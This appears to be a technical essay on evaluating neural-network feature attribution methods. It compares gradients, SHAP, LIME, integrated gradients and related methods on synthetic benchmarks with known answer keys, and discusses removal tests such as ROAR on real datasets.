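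With a key based on contributions, gradients can go from first place to last. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built a regression benchmark of this kind. Its inputs imitate monthly maps of sea surface temperature. Each row has 458 features, one for each point on a grid, and each feature is the local deviation from the usual temperature. The researchers drew a million rows from a normal distribution with the same correlations as real observations. The target is a sum with one term per grid point:

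y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Every Cᵢ is continuous and piecewise linear, with Cᵢ(0) = 0. Because the target is additive, the ground-truth contribution of feature i relative to a baseline of zeros is Cᵢ(xᵢ).

The network had six hidden layers, trained on 900,000 rows and explained slightly more than 99% of the variance on the other 100,000. Mamalakis and colleagues then computed the correlation between each method's attributions and the key for every test row. On average, the results were:

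| Method | Correlation with true contributions |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | about 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | about 0.8 |
| Ablation | about 0.8 |
| Gradients | about 0 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the row) | about 0 |

Mamalakis and colleagues describe gradients as a measure of sensitivity, which differs from attribution but can still offer insight into a network.

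The zero correlation is largely due to signs. In a linear model whose slopes and inputs are independent, normal and centred on zero, the slopes don't correlate with the contributions, because the sign of a contribution also depends on the sign of the input. The correlation between the absolute values of the slopes and contributions is 0.62. An overlap score ranks features by absolute value, so gradients would score much better on it than on this benchmark.

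The best methods reach only 0.8, even though the network explains 99% of the variance. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that the network only approximates the formula. Correlated inputs could make this worse, because a network can shift weight between neighbouring patches of ocean with little effect on its predictions.

More recent work also uses keys of this type. *XAI-Units* (2025) defines its true attributions relative to a baseline because most attribution methods use one. Katakam's linear task also has a contribution as its key, and it leaves saliency out of the comparison.

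A regression study from 2025, by Islam, Weber and colleagues, in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, tests SHAP and LIME on a boosted-tree model that predicts delays in flight take-off times. Its training data are synthetic rows that imitate confidential flight records. The reference attributions come from the researchers' own method, AddCBR. It gives each feature a weight, multiplies the weight by the feature's value, and rescales the products so that they add up to the prediction:

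γ = ŷ / Σ xⱼωⱼ

where ŷ is the prediction, ωⱼ the weight of feature j and γ the scaling factor. Islam and colleagues report that SHAP performs well on this task. They expected LIME to do worse because it standardises the feature values and so loses their original proportions.

This key has the same form as a contribution relative to zero, so it suits SHAP much better than a list of coefficients does. It also assumes that a feature has the same weight in every row, apart from the common scaling factor. Boosted trees can weight a feature differently from row to row, and a method that describes this correctly could lose points. The researchers found some support for their key by deleting features and recording how the predictions changed.

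*Causal Integrated Gradients* uses a third type of key, the effect that a feature has in the causal system behind the data. In one of its examples, the method gives x₂ an attribution of zero because x₂ has no independent effect beyond that of x₁. In the main benchmark, the method receives the true causal mechanisms, while ordinary integrated gradients receives no causal information. This separates the quality of the attribution from errors in learning the mechanisms, but users with real data won't have the true mechanisms.

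### Comparisons that survive a change of key

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that attributions have meaning only relative to the mathematical assumptions that define them. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions, including the baseline and the way a method alters its inputs. The benchmarks above give good reason to apply the same rule to answer keys, because gradients rank first against a key of slopes and last against a key of contributions, regardless of how well they do their job.

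Methods that estimate the same quantity can still be compared fairly. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and ablation all estimate contributions relative to zero, so their tie at about 0.8 on the ocean data is more informative than their lead over gradients. LIME, as Agarwal and colleagues configured it, estimates slopes, so its score of 0.910 on HELOC, compared with 1.000 for gradients, is a real shortfall. This is probably because LIME estimates 23 slopes from 1,000 random samples, while gradients are the exact slopes.

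Scoring against a list of planted features avoids part of the problem because it doesn't require a correct amount of credit for each feature. Slopes and contributions should both be larger for planted features than for noise, at least on average. Saliency's lead on the formulas of Shi and colleagues is therefore better evidence than its perfect score on HELOC, although ranking row by row around a baseline of zero still gives saliency an advantage. But in the simulations of Koenen and Wright, which also had a list of relevant features, versions of SHAP did better than gradients for nonlinear effects and large samples.

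The evidence for the effect of model fit is stronger, because researchers can measure it while keeping the method and the key fixed. Mamalakis and colleagues applied gradient times input to a linear regression as well as to their network. The regression explained 65% of the variance, and its attributions had an average correlation of about 0.55 with the key, compared with 0.8 for the network's attributions. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern with a different key and four different methods.

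### Planted interactions

*How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest example of the model mattering more than the method. Its datasets are for classification, with 1,000 rows each and features drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the RING task, the label is positive if the point (x₀, x₁) lies within a ring around the centre of the unit square. In XOR, it is positive if the point lies in the upper left or lower right quarter. RING+XOR uses four features and is positive if either rule applies, and a fourth task adds a noisy sum of two more features.

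The researchers added noise features until the data had up to 2,048 columns. They shuffled the columns in each of six rounds of training, so ties couldn't favour the planted features. They also averaged the absolute attributions over held-out rows before ranking. Their "best p" score is the overlap score under another name. The table gives its average over all dataset sizes for ten attribution methods applied to a neural network, and for a random forest's own importance measure:

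| Task | Planted features | Chance level | Ten attribution methods | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RING | 2 | 18% | 23.5% to 26.5% | 100% |
| XOR | 2 | 18% | 52.3% to 54.5% | 54.5% |
| RING+XOR | 4 | 20% | 32.9% to 36.2% | 88.8% |
| RING+XOR+SUM | 6 | 25% | 55.3% to 56.4% | 85.3% |

The chance levels are high because the averages include datasets with no noise features, on which any ranking scores 100%. After correcting for chance, the attribution methods score less than 0.11 on RING.

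The ten methods, which include saliency, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, ablation and an approximation of Shapley values, score almost the same. On RING, the best found 35 of 132 planted features and the worst found 31. The design removes the usual reasons for disagreement because all inputs have the same scale and are centred on the baseline, and averaging over rows stops a planted feature from losing credit when its value is near zero.

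The low score on RING is mostly due to the network. With more than 32 features, its predictions were close to chance, so there was little for any attribution method to find. Passemiers and colleagues point out that any faithful method will pick the wrong features if the network relies on accidental patterns.

A forest can score perfectly on RING without being good at finding interactions, because each ring feature carries some information on its own. For example, a point with x₀ very close to 0 or 1 always lies outside the ring. A measure that looked at one feature at a time also found both ring features in every dataset. In XOR, splitting the rows on either planted feature alone leaves both halves evenly mixed, so the forest's splitting rule doesn't favour a planted feature for the first split. The forest's score on XOR fell to the level of the attribution methods. The best result on XOR,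 81.8%, came from LassoNet, a network that learns to drop features during training.

The choice of method can still matter when the forest is held fixed. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, matched the forest's own importance measure on RING but scored 40.2% on XOR, 14 points below that measure. That gap is much larger than any among the ten methods on the neural network.

On a fifth dataset, which has correlated features, the researchers scored every method against two lists of correct features. The short list has the seven features that cause the target, and the long list has 81 that either cause it or are correlated with it through a common cause. With the short list, mRMR, a filter that picks informative features while avoiding redundant ones, scored 16.7% and saliency scored 14.3%. With the long list, saliency scored 9.5% and mRMR 6.6%. The difference with the short list is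 a single feature out of 42, so it could easily be luck. But the example shows that even listing the correct features requires a decision about what counts as correct.

The XOR problem has a direct equivalent in regression, since its label depends on the sign of a product of two centred features. If the target is a·c and both features are independent and centred on zero, the average target is zero on either side of any split on a or c, so a first split on either feature doesn't reduce a regression tree's error. Formula 8 of Shi and colleagues also contains this product, but it is easier because its a³ term makes a split on a reduce the error. Within each half, the average target then changes with c. To test whether a model and an attribution method can find a pure interaction, a regression benchmark needs a product of features that appear nowhere else in the formula.

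## Reading a score: what failed, and whether it holds on real data

A low overlap score can come from the dataset, the network, the attribution method or the code, and you can't tell which from the score alone. Four checks usually identify the cause. They take little compute because none of them requires training another network.

### Four checks for a low score

1. Measure how much of the target's variance the network explains on held-out rows, without label noise.
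2. Score random rankings with the same code as the real ones.
3. Apply the attribution method to the true formula instead of the trained network.
4. Rank the features by how much the network depends on them (the average squared change in the prediction after shuffling one column of the held-out rows), and score that ranking too.

The invented numbers below show the patterns to look for. Each row averages 20 datasets with 5 planted and 45 noise features, and each dataset has its own network. All rankings are global.

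| What is wrong | Held-out R² | Random ranking | Method on the formula | Permutation ranking of the network | Method on the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Dataset: two planted features are too weak | 0.99 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Dataset: the key lists a feature that the formula doesn't use | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Network hasn't learned the formula | 0.31 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
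| Method fails on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Faulty implementation | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

Random rankings should average 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.03 over 20 datasets. An average of 0.30 would mean that the scoring code is wrong. Scoring an attribution of zero for every feature is also useful, because random rankings contain no ties. This attribution will score 1 if the code breaks ties in favour of the planted columns.

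The formula doesn't use the noise features, so most methods give them exactly zero. Even a very weak planted feature ranks above them, which is why the second row has a perfect score on the formula. The feature's weakness shows up only in the results on the trained network. When R² is high but the permutation ranking misses planted features, the network predicts well without them, because they are either weak or replaceable by correlated features. When both are low, the network hasn't learned the formula.

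The permutation check should measure how much the predictions change when a feature is shuffled. The better-known version, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests, measures the rise in error instead and can miss a noise feature that the network has overfitted. Shuffling such a feature replaces one meaningless contribution with another of the same typical size, so the error stays about the same even though the predictions change.

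In the fifth row, the network depends on the right features but the method ranks others above them. Saliency would do this on a network whose output has tiny, steep ripples along the noise features. When the network has also learned badly, the method's top five features should be compared with the permutation ranking's top five. If the two lists mostly agree, the method is correctly identifying the features that the badly trained network depends on.

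A low score on the formula usually comes from a problem in the code, but some methods score low even when implemented correctly. Pattern, for example, gives no credit to a feature that matters only through a product. A small example worked by hand can distinguish the two causes. In the earlier example with 3x₁ − 5x₂, integrated gradients must return 3 and −5, so any other result means the software has a bug or a wrong setting. If the software returns the right numbers and the score on the formula is still low, the cause is the method's definition.

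### A unit test that exposed a library fault

*XAI-Units* turns this kind of check into a software package, named after the unit tests that programmers write for individual pieces of code. Most of its tests on tabular data pair a dataset with a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand, so they know exactly how the network uses each feature. Using a network also lets them test DeepLIFT, whose rules apply to network layers and not to arbitrary formulas.

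One test, Uncertainty, uses a classifier that computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. Some features add the same amount to every class score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so these common features should get no attribution. The test measures the mean squared attribution they receive, which the researchers call the mask error.

DeepLIFT, as implemented in the Captum library, had a mask error of 62.9, with a standard deviation of 80.5 over five runs, while every other method in the experiment had an error of 0.000. The original DeepLIFT paper suggests explaining the class scores rather than the probabilities, then normalising by subtracting each feature's average contribution over all classes. Captum instead normalised when explaining probabilities and didn't when explaining class scores.

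| What DeepLIFT explains | Mask error |
|---|---|
| Probabilities, with Captum's normalisation | 62.9 |
| Class scores, without normalisation | 0.991 |
| Class scores, with normalisation | 0.000 |

A two-class example shows why the normalisation matters. Let the class scores be

s₀ = 2x₁ + x₂ and s₁ = −x₁ + x₂

With both features at 1 and a baseline of zeros, x₁ contributes 2 to the first score and −1 to the second, while x₂ contributes 1 to each. Subtracting each feature's average across the two scores, 0.5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, leaves x₁ with a contribution of 1.5 to the first score and x₂ with 0. Zero is correct for x₂ because it affects both scores equally.

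The same faulty code had a mask error of only 0.002 on an ordinary trained network, so a benchmark that used only trained networks would probably have missed the fault. A regression model has no softmax, so this fault wouldn't affect it.

A sign error in reading LIME's output does affect regression. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, report that the reference LIME software stores two copies of its regression coefficients with opposite signs, and that the obvious one to read is the wrong one. An overlap score can't detect this error because it ranks features by absolute value. They caught it during development and added a unit test that fits LIME to a model whose output always rises with one feature, then checks that the feature's coefficient is positive.

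Hand-built networks can also make a method look worse than it would be in practice. In another *XAI-Units* test, one feature can cancel the effect of another. Integrated gradients had a mean squared error of 0.175 on the hand-built network but 0.060 on a trained one. The researchers suspect that the hand-built network pushes the relevant gradients to zero, while a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units.

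The answer key for that test is also debatable. If x alone would contribute 4 but c cancels it, the key assigns 4 to x and −4 to c. The Shapley value averages over both orders of revealing the features and assigns 2 and −2, so a perfect Shapley implementation would have a nonzero error.

### Removing features from real data

Passing every check on synthetic data doesn't guarantee good attributions on real data, which has no planted features to check against. The usual substitute is the deletion test, which removes the top-ranked features and measures how much worse the predictions get. But removing features creates unfamiliar inputs, which can mislead the model. In a medical example from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), masking unimportant regions of a scan pushed a classifier towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible.

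*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) retrains the model after each removal of features, a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain). If accuracy falls quickly, the removed features carried information that the rest couldn't replace. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests of attributions, because the new model learns from data with the same features removed.

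Katakam applied ROAR to two real datasets after testing AGOP-IxG on synthetic ones. Adult Income has 45,222 people and 104 columns, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Credit Card Default has 30,000 customers and 23 features. For each method, Katakam averaged the attributions over the training rows, replaced the top 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of features with their means, and trained a new network each time. The score is the area under the accuracy curve between 0% and 50% removal, so lower is better. Dividing it by 0.5 gives the average accuracy over that range:

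| Method | Adult, area | Adult, average accuracy | Credit, area | Credit, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.3940 | 78.8% | 0.3813 | 76.3% |
| Gradient times input | 0.3942 | 78.8% | 0.3834 | 76.7% |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 79.0% | 0.3743 | 74.9% |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 79.5% | 0.3755 | 75.1% |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 80.1% | 0.3787 | 75.7% |

AGOP-IxG had led most of the synthetic measures, but it came last on Adult Income and third on Credit. Katakam concludes that all five methods found comparably important features, since the areas on Adult differ by less than 0.007. But the gap between first and last place is several times the standard deviation between random seeds, which was at most 0.0023 on Adult. The gap also looks larger when compared with how much the features improve accuracy. About 75% of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a model that ignores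 every feature can reach 75% accuracy, and the full network reached only 81.5%. The difference of 1.3 percentage points is about a fifth of that range.

Katakam's explanation is that AGOP-IxG is designed for individual predictions, whereas ROAR tests a single ranking for the whole dataset. This may be part of the reason. Another possible reason is that the synthetic features were independent, while many columns in Adult Income carry the same information. For instance, the dataset has separate columns for "male" and "female", and removing either one loses no information. Accuracy rose slightly, to about 82%, when Katakam removed the top 5% to 10% of features as ranked by any method except LIME. Redundant columns can explain why accuracy didn't fall, but the rise suggests that the network also overfitted less with fewer inputs.

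The Credit results are harder to interpret. About 78% of the customers didn't default, so always predicting "no default" would be slightly more accurate than the full network, which has an accuracy of 77.4%. Removing every useful feature could therefore leave accuracy unchanged or improve it. A low area on this dataset may mostly show that the retrained networks overfitted badly.

### Faults of the removal test

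Even with a good network, ROAR can reject a correct attribution. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth et al., 2021) gives the example of a model that uses only x₁ when x₂ would work equally well. A new model trained without x₁ uses x₂ and is just as accurate, so ROAR scores x₁ as unimportant. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that the retrained model isn't the one the attributions describe, and that redundant information can hide the loss of a feature.

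When the removed features differ from row to row, as they do with images, the retrained model may also use the pattern of replaced values to help predict the label. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) discusses several studies that raised this concern. Katakam's version avoids the problem by removing the same columns from every row. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR results depend partly on the structure of the data, regardless of the quality of the model or the attributions, and advises against ranking methods by ROAR alone.

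Katakam's 200 retraining runs cover only the five methods and not a random ranking, so it is unknown whether any of the methods did better than removing columns at random. Sarpong and Commey treat a random ranking as part of the procedure.

AGOP-IxG led on synthetic data with independent features but came last on Adult, so a lead on independent features may not carry over to a different task with redundant ones. Neither result proves whether its attributions on real data are right or wrong.

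### Feature elimination on bank customers

Shi and colleagues tested real data in the opposite direction, by removing the least important features. Recursive feature elimination trains a model, drops the features it relies on least, and repeats. Traditionally it needs a model with readable weights. Their version trains a neural network and uses an attribution method to decide what to drop:

1. Train the network on the current features.
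2. Compute each feature's importance on validation rows.
3. Drop the least important half.
4. Repeat until about three features remain.

The task was to predict which customers of the bank Santander were dissatisfied, using 369 features. Because few customers were dissatisfied, the researchers discarded most of the satisfied ones and kept 6,016 rows. They repeated the experiment five times with each of their four attribution methods and compared the results with feature elimination by linear models, decision trees and support vector machines.

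In the text, they name ablation, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT as consistently better than the classical models, but they don't mention saliency, which had ranked first on the synthetic formulas. This omission is a reason not to assume that the synthetic ranking holds on real data, though it doesn't prove that saliency did worse.

One plausible reason saliency might struggle on these data is that many Santander columns are zero for nearly every customer. If a column is always zero, the first-layer weights attached to it keep their random starting values throughout training. Saliency then gives a nonzero score to a column that has no effect on any prediction. Ablation, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, all with a baseline of zeros, correctly give it a score of zero. The synthetic formulas can't reveal this weakness because all their features vary by the same amount.

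Part of attribution-based elimination's advantage over the classical models came from the neural network's better predictions. To separate this from the effect of feature selection, Shi and colleagues trained a neural network on the features the classical models chose. Attribution-based elimination still clearly beat the linear and support vector models, but the decision tree did about as well, and better when very few features remained.

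They also ran the procedure on the last five of their synthetic formulas, where they could check the chosen features. The procedure had a higher overlap score and a lower prediction error than classical elimination on all five, but took much longer. On Santander, only the prediction error is available, and several sets of three features might predict equally well.

### Planting features in real data

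Zhou and colleagues combine real inputs with a known answer. They first weaken the link between inputs and labels by keeping each label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. From the original inputs alone, no model can have an expected accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r. They then add a visible change to the inputs, such as a watermark, that depends on the new label. A model whose accuracy is clearly above the limit must be using this change.

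In their main experiment, r was 0.5, so the original photographs of birds were useless for predicting the labels. The researchers trained 100 networks with five kinds of change, including blurring, a shift in colour and a watermark. About 70 of the networks were more than 95% accurate, and for these almost all the attribution should have been inside the changed region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% inside the region. The regions covered 40% of the image on average, so spreading the attribution evenly would have given 40%, and SHAP was about halfway from that to a perfect score.

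A test on beer reviews had a worse result. The researchers assigned labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network was more than 97% accurate, which it could achieve only by using the articles. Its attention weights, which some people use as attributions, gave the articles 8.6% of the total, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

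Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run of this kind before applying an attribution method to a real model. To adapt the idea to regression, one can rescale the real target to a variance of 1, append a random column z that is independent of everything else, and add to the target a function of z that also has a variance of 1. A model that explains more than half of the new target's variance must be using z. The other columns keep their real distributions and correlations, which synthetic generators usually simplify. However, only z has a known role, and it is independent of the other columns, so the test doesn't show how a method treats correlated predictive features.

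### Synthetic rows that imitate flight records

Islam and colleagues instead imitated a whole dataset. They started from more than seven million European flight records from 2019, with 42 features, and grouped similar flights into six clusters. They took 300 flights from each cluster and made 100 slightly altered copies of each flight, for a total of 180,000 rows. They altered the numerical features and left categorical ones, such as airports, unchanged.

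The copies closely resemble the originals when compared one feature at a time. The average difference was about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (completely different distributions). This comparison doesn't test whether the copies preserve the relationships between features.

The data only partly preserves the relationship between the features and the target, because the researchers drew each flight's delay at random from the range of its cluster. The features can predict which cluster a flight belongs to, but within a cluster they have no real effect on the delay. The design has no formula and no planted features, so the answer key has to come from the AddCBR method.

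They compared rankings with nDCG, a measure from search engine evaluation that gives more weight to the top of the list. SHAP averaged 0.852 and LIME 0.844, which may be only slightly better than chance on individual flights. If a feature's relevance is its position in the key's ranking, counted from the bottom, random rankings of 42 features average 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.039. The published standard deviations are similar, at 0.038 for SHAP and 0.039 for LIME. This comparison with chance depends on a guess about how the researchers defined relevance. The global rankings agree better with the key, as SHAP shares all of the key's top five features and LIME shares three.

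### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer score an explanation without an answer key by testing how well it can reproduce the model's predictions. For SHAP, they sort the rows by the value of one feature, divide them into 20 bins, and average that feature's attributions in each bin. The averages form a curve that shows the feature's effect at each value. They add up the curves of all features, plus a constant, to get a new predictor, and score it by the share of the variance in the model's predictions that it explains on held-out rows.

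They also tested LIME and two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction when one feature is set to a given value in every row. Accumulated local effects add up the changes in the prediction over small steps, which avoids unrealistic combinations of features. The average scores over 13 real datasets and four types of model were:

| Method | Variance explained |
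|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 |
| LIME | 0.540 |

SHAP scored lower than partial dependence on each of five synthetic designs with independent features, though only by 0.005 on average. On the real datasets, SHAP led by 0.096 and won on 12 of the 13. Selbæk and Hammer prove that, with independent features, no sum of one-feature curves can match the model more closely than the sum of the partial dependence curves, so SHAP can't beat partial dependence there. This guarantee doesn't hold when features are correlated. Someone who tested the methods only on independent features would have picked the wrong one for these real datasets.

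LIME scores low mostly because its attributions are on the wrong scale. When the researchers multiplied each curve by a fitted constant, LIME's score rose from 0.540 to 0.762, while SHAP's rose only from 0.798 to 0.823. Attributions that are all too small by the same factor would not lower LIME's result on an overlap score.

The study also includes a way to test any evaluation measure on real data. The researchers damaged explanations on purpose, for example by shuffling the values along each curve, and checked how often each measure gave the original a better score than the damaged version. Their own measure did so in 99.5% of cases. Infidelity, which tests whether attributions predict the effect of small random changes to the input, did so in only 34.7%. Two measures of how concentrated the attributions are did so in 28.3% and 29.1%.

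The main limitation is that a sum of one-feature curves can't represent interactions. Suppose a model computes a·c, where a and c are independent and centred on zero. SHAP correctly gives each feature half of the product, but at any fixed value of a, these attributions average to zero because c does. The same holds for c, so both curves are flat and the rebuilt predictor explains nothing. Ranking features by the average size of these attributions would still put a and c first, with an overlap score of 1.
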